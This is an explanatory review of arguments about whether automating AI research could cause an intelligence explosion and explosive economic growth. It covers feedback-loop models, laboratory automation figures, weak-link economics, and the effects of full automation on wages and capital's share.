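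Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. AI companies have partly got round this in mathematics and coding by letting models learn from their own attempts, which are automatically checked for success. This approach suits AI research fairly well, since an AI agent can change a program, run it and measure the effect. It suits biology less well, because checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A data shortage might therefore narrow the range of subjects in which AI improves more than it slows the research loop.

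### How long each round takes

Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every improvement had to wait for a new training run that long, the feedback loop could repeat at most four times a year, however many automated researchers the company had.

Eth and Davidson treat long training runs and limited compute as the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, but find plausible ways around both. A company can keep improving the same model after its main training, or make training more efficient so that the next model reaches a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues mention both methods but say it is unclear how far either can go.

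Their own projection of a tenfold pace after 17 months shows the problem. Efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, but the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth only about two weeks. To keep up that pace with three-month training runs, each new model would have to be more than fifty times as efficient as the one before, unless most of the gains came from improvements that need no new run.

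Ord examines what the length of a round, the generation time, does to an explosion. He uses a toy case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems then take over the work of making computers faster. After one more doubling, the digital researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

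2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

An unlimited number of doublings fits into four years, so computing speed reaches a vertical asymptote. Real chip-making would not behave like this, as Ord says, because it needs more and more labour and capital, and factories take time to produce a new generation of chips. In the hypothetical case, the asymptote arises because each round is shorter than the last, even though the improvement in every round is the same, a doubling.

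Ord proves that this holds generally when progress comes in separate rounds. A vertical asymptote requires generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for all the rounds to fit into a finite period. If each of Solomonoff's rounds had taken two years divided by its number (2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on), the rounds would still have shrunk towards zero, but their total length would have grown without limit, so there would have been no asymptote.

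Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed. For example, a system might start with a capability of 1 and add the square of its current capability every six months. It would go from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806 within two years. The percentage gain grows each round, but capability always stays finite. If the same rule worked continuously instead of in rounds, capability would reach infinity after six months. The growth equation behind most estimates of r also leaves out generation time, so the vertical asymptotes it produces are weak evidence about real laboratories.

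Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can fall to nearly zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But that software is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Improving a model through its main training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

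He also lists ceilings that progress might reach:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- **Resources.** Our solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far below the most intelligent system that the same compute could support.
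- **Training data.** Much knowledge, especially the kind people can't put into words, may be missing from the data.
- **The starting point.** Progress may stall earlier because of limitations in the AI system that began it.

These ceilings could all be far above human ability, so an explosion could still be large. That remains true if there is a minimum generation time. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's case could take less than a month. The first five would take 46.5 months, and computing speed would then double every month. There would be no asymptote, but each month would bring as much progress as the first two years had, which would easily count as an intelligence explosion. Ord himself warns that running AI research at ten times its human pace, even with no further acceleration, would bring many of the same dangers.

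### A test of the loop's present strength

All these objections concern what might happen once AI does most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stay fixed. A software intelligence explosion would require this kind of acceleration.

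Their test follows a small improvement once round the loop. More efficient software makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and more research effort produces more efficient software. Acceleration sustains itself if the improvement comes back larger than it set out:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

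The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 estimate that covers only the main phase of training. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Because the two growth rates are equal, the return to research is 1.

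The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Across past models, more training compute has gone with a higher score, and the slope of that relationship gives a value of about 6.5, which means that doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. Applying this number to software assumes that doubling efficiency raises capability exactly as much as doubling compute, which is doubtful if some methods help only at large scale.

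If the other two terms are 1 and 6.5, the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, meaning that each extra point on the index would have to add more than that to the laboratory's research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research over 15% more productive.

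Almost no direct evidence exists on the middle term, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain spread evenly over those 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

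There are good reasons to think 9% is too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% a point. A given percentage gain in engineers' productivity also raises research effort by a smaller percentage, because research depends on compute as well as labour. In addition, the fourfold figure came from people using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model's score.

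The current value may still be much higher than the average. If the last 8 of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those 8 would be worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. They cite several figures for the growth of software efficiency, and each implies a different threshold if research effort triples every year and the other inputs stay the same:

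| Growth of software efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5-fold (main training, largest scales) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest figure, 9% would be enough, so the verdict of "not yet" depends on an input that researchers disagree about widely. Tadepalli finds the same weakness by another method. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Even the highest figure doesn't show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the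 share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### What the laboratories have measured

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's R&D work that AI did under only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that by August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of Anthropic's R&D work. These are the company's own ratings, on a scale that Epoch AI designed.

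A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is rapid automation, but it needn't speed up progress by a similar amount. If AI did 26% of the work and nothing else changed, the same staff could get about 35% more done. The true effect may be larger, because AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, if the tasks it has taken over weren't the ones holding research back. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody claims that the company's models were improving eight times as fast.

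AI research still needs people for some debugging. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Models are also weak at choosing the next step in a project, though they seem to be improving. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on these choices, its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

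Insiders' accounts of the overall pace differ somewhat from outside measurements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Chan and colleagues, including one from Anthropic, describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and say that an explosion would be a qualitative break from it.

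METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI capability, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Chan and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. But over the same years, companies hired many more researchers and bought many more chips. The faster growth therefore doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue even if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing.

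The time horizon is also becoming harder to use. The longest tasks in METR's tests take a person 16 hours, and METR says the current version can't measure horizons beyond that. A deeper problem, which Ord identifies, is that a system whose success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9% can work ten times as long between failures. A system that never failed would have an infinite time horizon on such tasks, but it might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas. A sharp rise in the time horizon could therefore mean that AI has mastered the tasks in the test, without explosive growth in anything else.

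Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a vertical asymptote, because whether one exists depends on the whole future course of the process. If growth in some score rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, and kept rising at that steady pace, the score would never reach an asymptote, though observers might conclude that it was heading for one. The same limit applies to Cunningham and colleagues' test. A result above 1 would be evidence that progress was feeding on itself at the time, but a later bottleneck could still stop it.

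### Data that would narrow the dispute

Much of the missing information is in the companies' accounts. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how laboratories divide their R&D spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They found no public data on the last of these. The spending shares would show how much each input contributes if companies spend sensibly, moving money towards whatever yields the most progress per dollar until no further move helps.

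They also ask for the training compute of models since 2024, which would give a better estimate of how fast software efficiency is growing. Ord would also ask for the generation time, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Steadily shorter rounds would be a reason to expect acceleration even before it showed up in test scores.

Only an experiment could show directly whether research labour can replace compute. A laboratory could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. If extra labour helped almost as much with little compute as with plenty, the objection that scarce compute will limit progress would be much weaker. This experiment would be expensive, but varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is a survey asking research managers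 how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report figures like these. Existing rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI inside a laboratory or don't specify what the company must report. Because companies use their newest systems internally first, a good deal of automation could happen before outsiders knew of it. Even with complete reporting, the σ measured in a trial may not hold under full automation, because a trial might double or triple the labour available to a team, whereas full automation could multiply it by thousands.

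## Whether faster AI research would quickly transform the economy

A laboratory could make its AI systems a thousand times more efficient without any bakery, hospital or building site producing more. A software intelligence explosion would take place inside a few data centres. Before it changed how much the world produces, companies would have to turn its results into products, find customers, adapt factories and comply with laws. Forecasts of the economic effect vary widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, with people who think it could push the growth of world output above 30% a year. At 30% a year, the world economy would be almost fourteen times as large after ten years.

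### Good at algorithms, less good at everything else

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, the ability to improve AI algorithms, from broad capability, the ability to do economically valuable work in general. The research loop needs only narrow capability. A system that finds a cheaper way to train models helps build its successor even if it can't run a clinic.

AI could improve quickly at some narrow tasks because the results are easy to check. This is true of games, coding and much of mathematics, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the world outside the laboratory. Results are harder to check in a hospital that changes its staff rota. It may take months to find out whether patients do better, and doctors may disagree about what "better" means. Cunningham and colleagues imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational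 chemistry, while progress in messier fields remains slow.

In their model, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms doesn't include broad capability. For broad capability to accelerate too, it has to keep responding to improvements in the algorithms. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency makes a system 10% more useful in ordinary work, the next doubling 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Even if the doublings came faster and faster, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. This might happen if ordinary work required data that better algorithms couldn't supply, such as records of how experienced nurses calm frightened patients.

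The gap could also close suddenly. A system working only to raise test scores might discover a method that lets models learn from a few examples and keep learning while in use, which would help in almost every job. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but nobody has measured the two kinds of capability separately. If they are right, the people who control the leading systems could for a time be far ahead of everyone else in software and mathematics but still depend on others for electricity, repairs and food.

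### How research, chips and output could reinforce one another

Revenue can also speed up AI progress, because better systems earn more money, which pays for more chips to develop still better systems. A single company can benefit from this loop long before the effects appear in national statistics, and Cunningham and colleagues report that AI laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But outside investors who expect future profits fund most of the laboratories' spending. If the economy grows too slowly to support ever larger investments, the loop weakens.

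*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research loops and the economic loop in one model. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that output approaches infinity within a finite time, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their plain-language column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the condition is that every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

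The loops can sustain an acceleration together even if none is strong enough to do so alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. The number of AI workers that an economy can run depends on the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and the dollars available. Suppose that 1% more AI workers eventually leads to 0.3% more efficient software, 0.5% more computing power per dollar and 0.3% more money for computers. The number of AI workers then rises by a further 1.1%, so each round of growth is larger than the last. If the gain in computing power per dollar were only 0.3%, the further rise would be 0.9% and the process would fade.

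Using historical estimates of the returns to research effort, Davidson and colleagues find that growth would become explosive once AI automated just 13% of tasks in every sector, including research. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because hardware research has suffered much less from diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere produces a vertical asymptote within six years.

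The figure of 13% is low because the model sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks at 1. Each doubling of AI workers then raises output by the same percentage, however many there already are. In a restaurant, doubling the robot dishwashers would always lead to more meals, even with only one cook. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they consider important. They also show that growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Even without bottlenecks, an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the asymptote.

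Better software can run on existing computers, while more chips require factories, machine tools and power stations. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain an acceleration alone, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops most likely to keep accelerating are therefore the slowest. An acceleration that relied on chip factories would give legislatures, rival companies and ordinary savers much more time to respond than one that ran on software.

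### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They calculate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold.

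Their cautious scenario begins when AI systems match the combined research effort of all human scientists. It assumes that training runs can't get any larger and that no software feedback loop takes hold. AI research effort would still grow fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade, a thousand times more than they think necessary.

That margin would easily cover a shortage of experiments that made each hour of thought a hundred times less productive. But if thought and experiments had to be combined in fixed proportions, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests for AI research, no amount of extra thought would be enough.

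MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that society would have a strong reason to move people and money into running more experiments. These remedies look promising for new materials, where many small tests can run at the same time, but less so for a drug trial that has to wait five years to see whether a cancer returns.

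They also point out that the pace of technology as a whole is an average across fields, so a century of progress could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine did not advance. This answers the objection about technology but not the one about the economy, because new mathematics would raise the average without producing physical goods such as houses.

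### Robots that build robots

To transform physical production, AI has to do manual work or direct people who do it. Machines have always needed people to work with them, so adding machines alone eventually stopped raising output. Robots that could mine ore, make parts and build factories would remove that limit, because the industrial base could expand itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion.

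They see two main barriers, control and cost. They compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Control is largely a software problem, which an intelligence explosion might solve. Costs usually fall as production grows. The price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has dropped by about a quarter with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same curve, total production would have to reach about 150 times what the world has produced so far before they became ten times cheaper. That is possible, but manufacturers would have to build, and customers would have to buy, many robots while they were still expensive.

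The transition might begin with AI systems directing human labourers. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this first stage would raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The estimate assumes that AI guidance makes each worker about twice as productive, that better-run organisations triple output, and that twice as many people do manual work. Together these give a twelvefold increase, which the essay rounds down to ten. The largest factor, better organisation, is also the hardest to check in advance, because no economy has ever had managers that good.

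In the second stage, robots take over physical work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates the speed of this stage from input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. If labour were no constraint, today's mines, power stations and factories could produce a second set of themselves in about a year, whereas physical output now takes decades to double. If output doubled every year, a country that automated its industry two years before a rival could soon make four times as much, including weapons.

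This estimate covers growth after robots can do all physical work, so it gives no start date. Input-output tables record quantities and prices, so the time needed to build a mine or a power station has to be estimated from other sources. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview about the estimate, argues that the economy would still double every year under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and that competition would make it hard for any country to choose slow growth. Energy would not be an early limit, because according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people use about 0.01% as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight.

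### Why the slowest tasks may set the pace

The best reason to expect a slower transformation comes from the history of computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who notes that a modern desktop is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. Users' productivity has not risen in proportion, and the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

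Jones explains this with weak links. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although millions of other parts worked. Production resembles the shuttle if tasks are complements. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If σ between tasks were ½, an unlimited supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer. The same formula gives the most that an economy could gain from unlimited machine work in a larger share of its tasks, with everything else held fixed:

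| Share of output from tasks that machines do without limit | Highest possible output compared with today |
|---:|---:|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit |

Moving the freed workers into the remaining tasks would raise these limits, but most of the gain would still come at the end. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. He adds that the dangers may arrive sooner than the benefits, since breaking one link can do great harm.

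Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to American data and find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Most of the benefit of automating a task therefore comes later, as the machine keeps improving. At 3 points a year, its advantage over the worker takes about 23 years to double.

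Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an early draft in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere". The blog's own forecast is at least 30%, because its author expects automation earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

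Weak links alone therefore don't determine whether growth would be explosive. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is possible even with weak links, while Jones and Tonetti accept rapid progress in AI but find slow growth in most of their scenarios. The two groups disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the last, hardest tasks. The distinction between narrow and broad capability matters most here, because a narrow explosion would improve the strong links and leave the weak ones unchanged.

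### AI as a normal technology

Even after an AI system can do a job, years may pass before anyone lets it. This is the central argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They distinguish three stages, of which only the first can move as fast as laboratory research: progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations.

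Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around small motors and changed how they organised and trained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption faces similar delays, and that in medicine or transport it also faces safety rules. A self-driving car company has to learn from driving on real roads, and it can't expand faster than it can show that its cars are safe.

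Telephone exchanges followed the same pattern. The economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that automating the work of American operators took about twenty years, from 1920 to 1940, although the technology already existed.

Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI system could help redesign the workplace around itself. It could read a firm's records, rewrite its software, train its staff and answer the regulator's questions. New firms could also organize around AI from the start and take customers from those that were slow to change. If past technologies spread slowly mainly because too few people understood them, AI would remove much of that delay.

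Faster AI research would remove less of the delay that comes from trust, law and politics. A hospital board may want three years of results before it lets a machine prescribe drugs, and a more capable machine can't produce them any sooner. Opponents can also stop the physical work AI depends on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a press report that American developers have cancelled $85 billion of data-centre projects in three years. The normal-technology view is therefore strongest for regulated, physical and dangerous work, and weakest for work already done on a computer inside a single company. AI research is the second kind, so slow adoption elsewhere is poor evidence that adoption will be slow in AI laboratories.

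### What has reached the economy so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. A firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts, so the answers show how many firms use AI but not how much work it does for them.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers. These figures leave out the benefit people get from AI without paying for it. Researchers in a separate study asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up their chatbots, and estimated that this benefit was well above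 AI companies' revenue.

Employment data suggest that AI is affecting young workers. Using payroll records of American workers from ADP, a large payroll company, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The figure measures the gap between the two groups, not the share of jobs lost. If employment had fallen by 4% in the exposed jobs and risen by 10% among the peers, the gap would be the same.

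AI is a plausible cause of the fall in employment among beginners, since it is better at a beginner's textbook tasks than at a veteran's judgement. But interest rates also rose sharply from 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, often starting with new recruits. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI are in those companies. Comparing workers within the same firm controls for some of this, but not for a firm's decision to stop training juniors for reasons unrelated to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, which fits an effect on beginners better than a general loss of jobs.

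### Why these figures can't test a world of full automation

These measurements all come from an economy in which machines still need people. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, went further in the same conversation with Patel and said that, in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated. A factory may have hardly any workers, but people made its machines, mined the metal for them and maintain the power lines. Economists who count the whole supply chain find that capital receives only about half of the income from American computers and electronic products, and workers receive the rest.

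The table of weak links shows that if machines could do tasks worth 10% of output without limit, the economy would grow by about a tenth in all, a modest boost like that from many earlier inventions. The boost would look the same whether machines were going to stop at 10% or go on to 100%, so slow growth in 2026 is weak evidence against an explosion later. It is no evidence for one either, and the models that predict explosive growth also take their estimates of returns to research from a time when people did the research.

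Better data would still help show how far automation can go. Imas complained to Patel that the main American database of tasks and occupations is poor and rarely updated, and that nobody knows how much extra customers would pay to keep a human doctor or teacher involved. Trammell expects some goods eventually to have no human work anywhere in their supply chain. With the first such good, economists could see for the first time whether a product's output grows when it doesn't depend on any worker.

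## The case that owners gain while workers lose

If machines could make and deliver a product with no human help at any stage, none of its price would go to wages. It would all go to the owners of the machines and of the resources used. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when it arrived, or to their heirs, unless governments redistributed wealth on a large scale.

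Trammell and Patel borrow the mechanism from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor, and large fortunes earn higher returns because their owners can hire better managers and choose from more investments. Trammell and Patel think this argument will probably hold in the future, even though Piketty was wrong about the past.

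### Why workers used to share in the gains

Saving by the rich used to lower the return on capital and raise wages, which limited the inequality that saving could cause. A bakery with one baker, for example, gains a good deal from a second oven and almost nothing from a tenth. If owners keep buying ovens, each oven earns less, while bakers become scarce and can ask for more. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who hold all the oases in a desert. If they dig new wells until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less from it in total.

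Whether this happens depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution (σ). Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that machines do not easily replace workers. The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, as one would expect if production needs both. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. Piketty's main evidence to the contrary was a dip in the capital share in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when regulation of capital was also unusually heavy.

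Robots that could run the ovens and build more robots would remove the limit, because the tenth oven would no longer need a baker. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" a little more loosely than this, to mean that capital is abundant and every good has a machine-made version that buyers accept as a reasonable substitute. Some people might still work under this definition, and wages might even be very high.

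### A falling share and a falling wage

A standard production formula shows how much pay can rise while the labour share falls. It gives machines (K) and labour (L) equal weight:

output = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose there is one unit of labour, and the number of machines grows from 1 to 100. Output starts at 1, and half of it goes to each side. The results for different values of σ are:

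| σ between machines and workers | Output | Capital share | Wage compared with the start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1% | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 | 91% | 5.5 times |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 99% | unchanged |

When σ is 0.5, the owners are in the same position as the oasis owners. They have a hundred times as many machines, but their total income falls from 0.5 to 0.02. When σ is 2, the owners take 91% of the income and the workers' share falls from half to an eleventh. But total income is now 30.25, so the workers receive 2.75, which is 5.5 times the 0.5 they began with. Their wage rises more than in the first row, where they receive nearly all the income of a much poorer economy.

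Even in the last row, where a machine can replace a worker completely, the wage stays the same. But this example changes only the number of machines. For wages to fall, something else must also change, such as machines becoming able to do tasks that only people could do before.

### How wages can fall

If a firm can rent a machine that does a bookkeeper's work for $5 an hour, it won't pay a bookkeeper more than $5, whatever she used to earn. She can look for a job that machines can't do yet, but other bookkeepers will look for those jobs too, and the added competition will push down their pay.

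In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens as machines take over more tasks on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people. But it also pushes wages down by leaving fewer of those tasks, so more workers crowd into each one.

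In one example, there are ten units of capital for every unit of labour, and the tasks are strong complements. The wage rises almost sevenfold as machines take over the first four fifths of the tasks, then begins to fall shortly afterwards. By the time machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, the wage has dropped by about 85%, back to where it started, although output is eleven times as large.

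In the model, wages collapse before full automation because the tasks only humans can do no longer employ everyone. Some people have to take work that machines can also do, and employers pay them only what a machine would cost for the same work. Because workers are interchangeable, employers needn't pay more than that for the other tasks either.

Investment can delay or reverse the fall, because a larger stock of machines makes people scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate this race between automation and investment in four scenarios:

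| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |

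The timelines of 20 and 5 years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the simulations are not evidence about timing. They show that wages can rise forever if hard tasks never run out and enough of them remain at each stage, but that wages collapse once machines can do everything, however much people save.

The averages also don't show differences between workers. When Korinek and Suh let workers' skills vary in their model, a shrinking group of "superstars" who do work that machines can't yet do earns more and more, while most people's pay collapses. A surgeon with an unusual speciality could do better than many shareholders for a while.

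"Collapse" here means a fall from a peak, which needn't leave workers poorer than they are today. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages settle at the cost of the compute that could do the same work, and that on average this is more than people earned before AGI. Labour's share of income still tends to zero, because compute keeps growing while the amount of human work doesn't.

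One reason to expect such a floor is that, if production requires only people and machines, people can always ignore the machines and work for one another. On average, they can't do worse than they would in an economy without machines, though a particular worker may. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage also ends up at that level.

The floor disappears if people need something that the owners of machines also want. Suppose a plot of land can either grow food for one worker or hold solar panels that power ten machines, each doing as much work as she does. Leaving aside the cost of the machines, their owner could pay up to ten times her wage to rent the plot. She could no longer afford the land that grows her food, even though she was as productive as ever. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed supply of something such as minerals likewise makes wages fall further, and it eventually stops growth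 too.

It is uncertain whether land or energy would become that scarce. According to Trammell and Patel, natural resources now account for only about 5% of world income, with few signs of a rise. For some time, then, workers could gain more from cheaper machine-made food than they lose from competition for land. The danger to subsistence would be greatest late in an industrial explosion, when solar panels and factories cover much of the Earth, and it would fall on people who have no land, shares or claim to public support.

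Restrepo also compares human brains with computers, citing estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers have a combined peak capacity of about 10^21. On those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far too few to replace eight billion people. He suggests that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, and that humanity's share would then be too small to notice.

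But the wage depends on how much compute a machine needs to do the job, which may be much less than a brain uses. Epoch AI's estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could run implies that each needs far less compute than a brain, at least on a narrow range of tasks. Better software would lower the ceiling on wages even if the number of chips stayed the same.

### The reply from comparative advantage

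Economists often answer such forecasts with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any typist may still hire one, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on law. Similarly, machines that were better than people at everything would still have limited time, so their owners could gain by leaving some work to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, apply the idea to the common comparison of people to ants. A superior AI might still gain by trading with the ants, because its time would have other uses.

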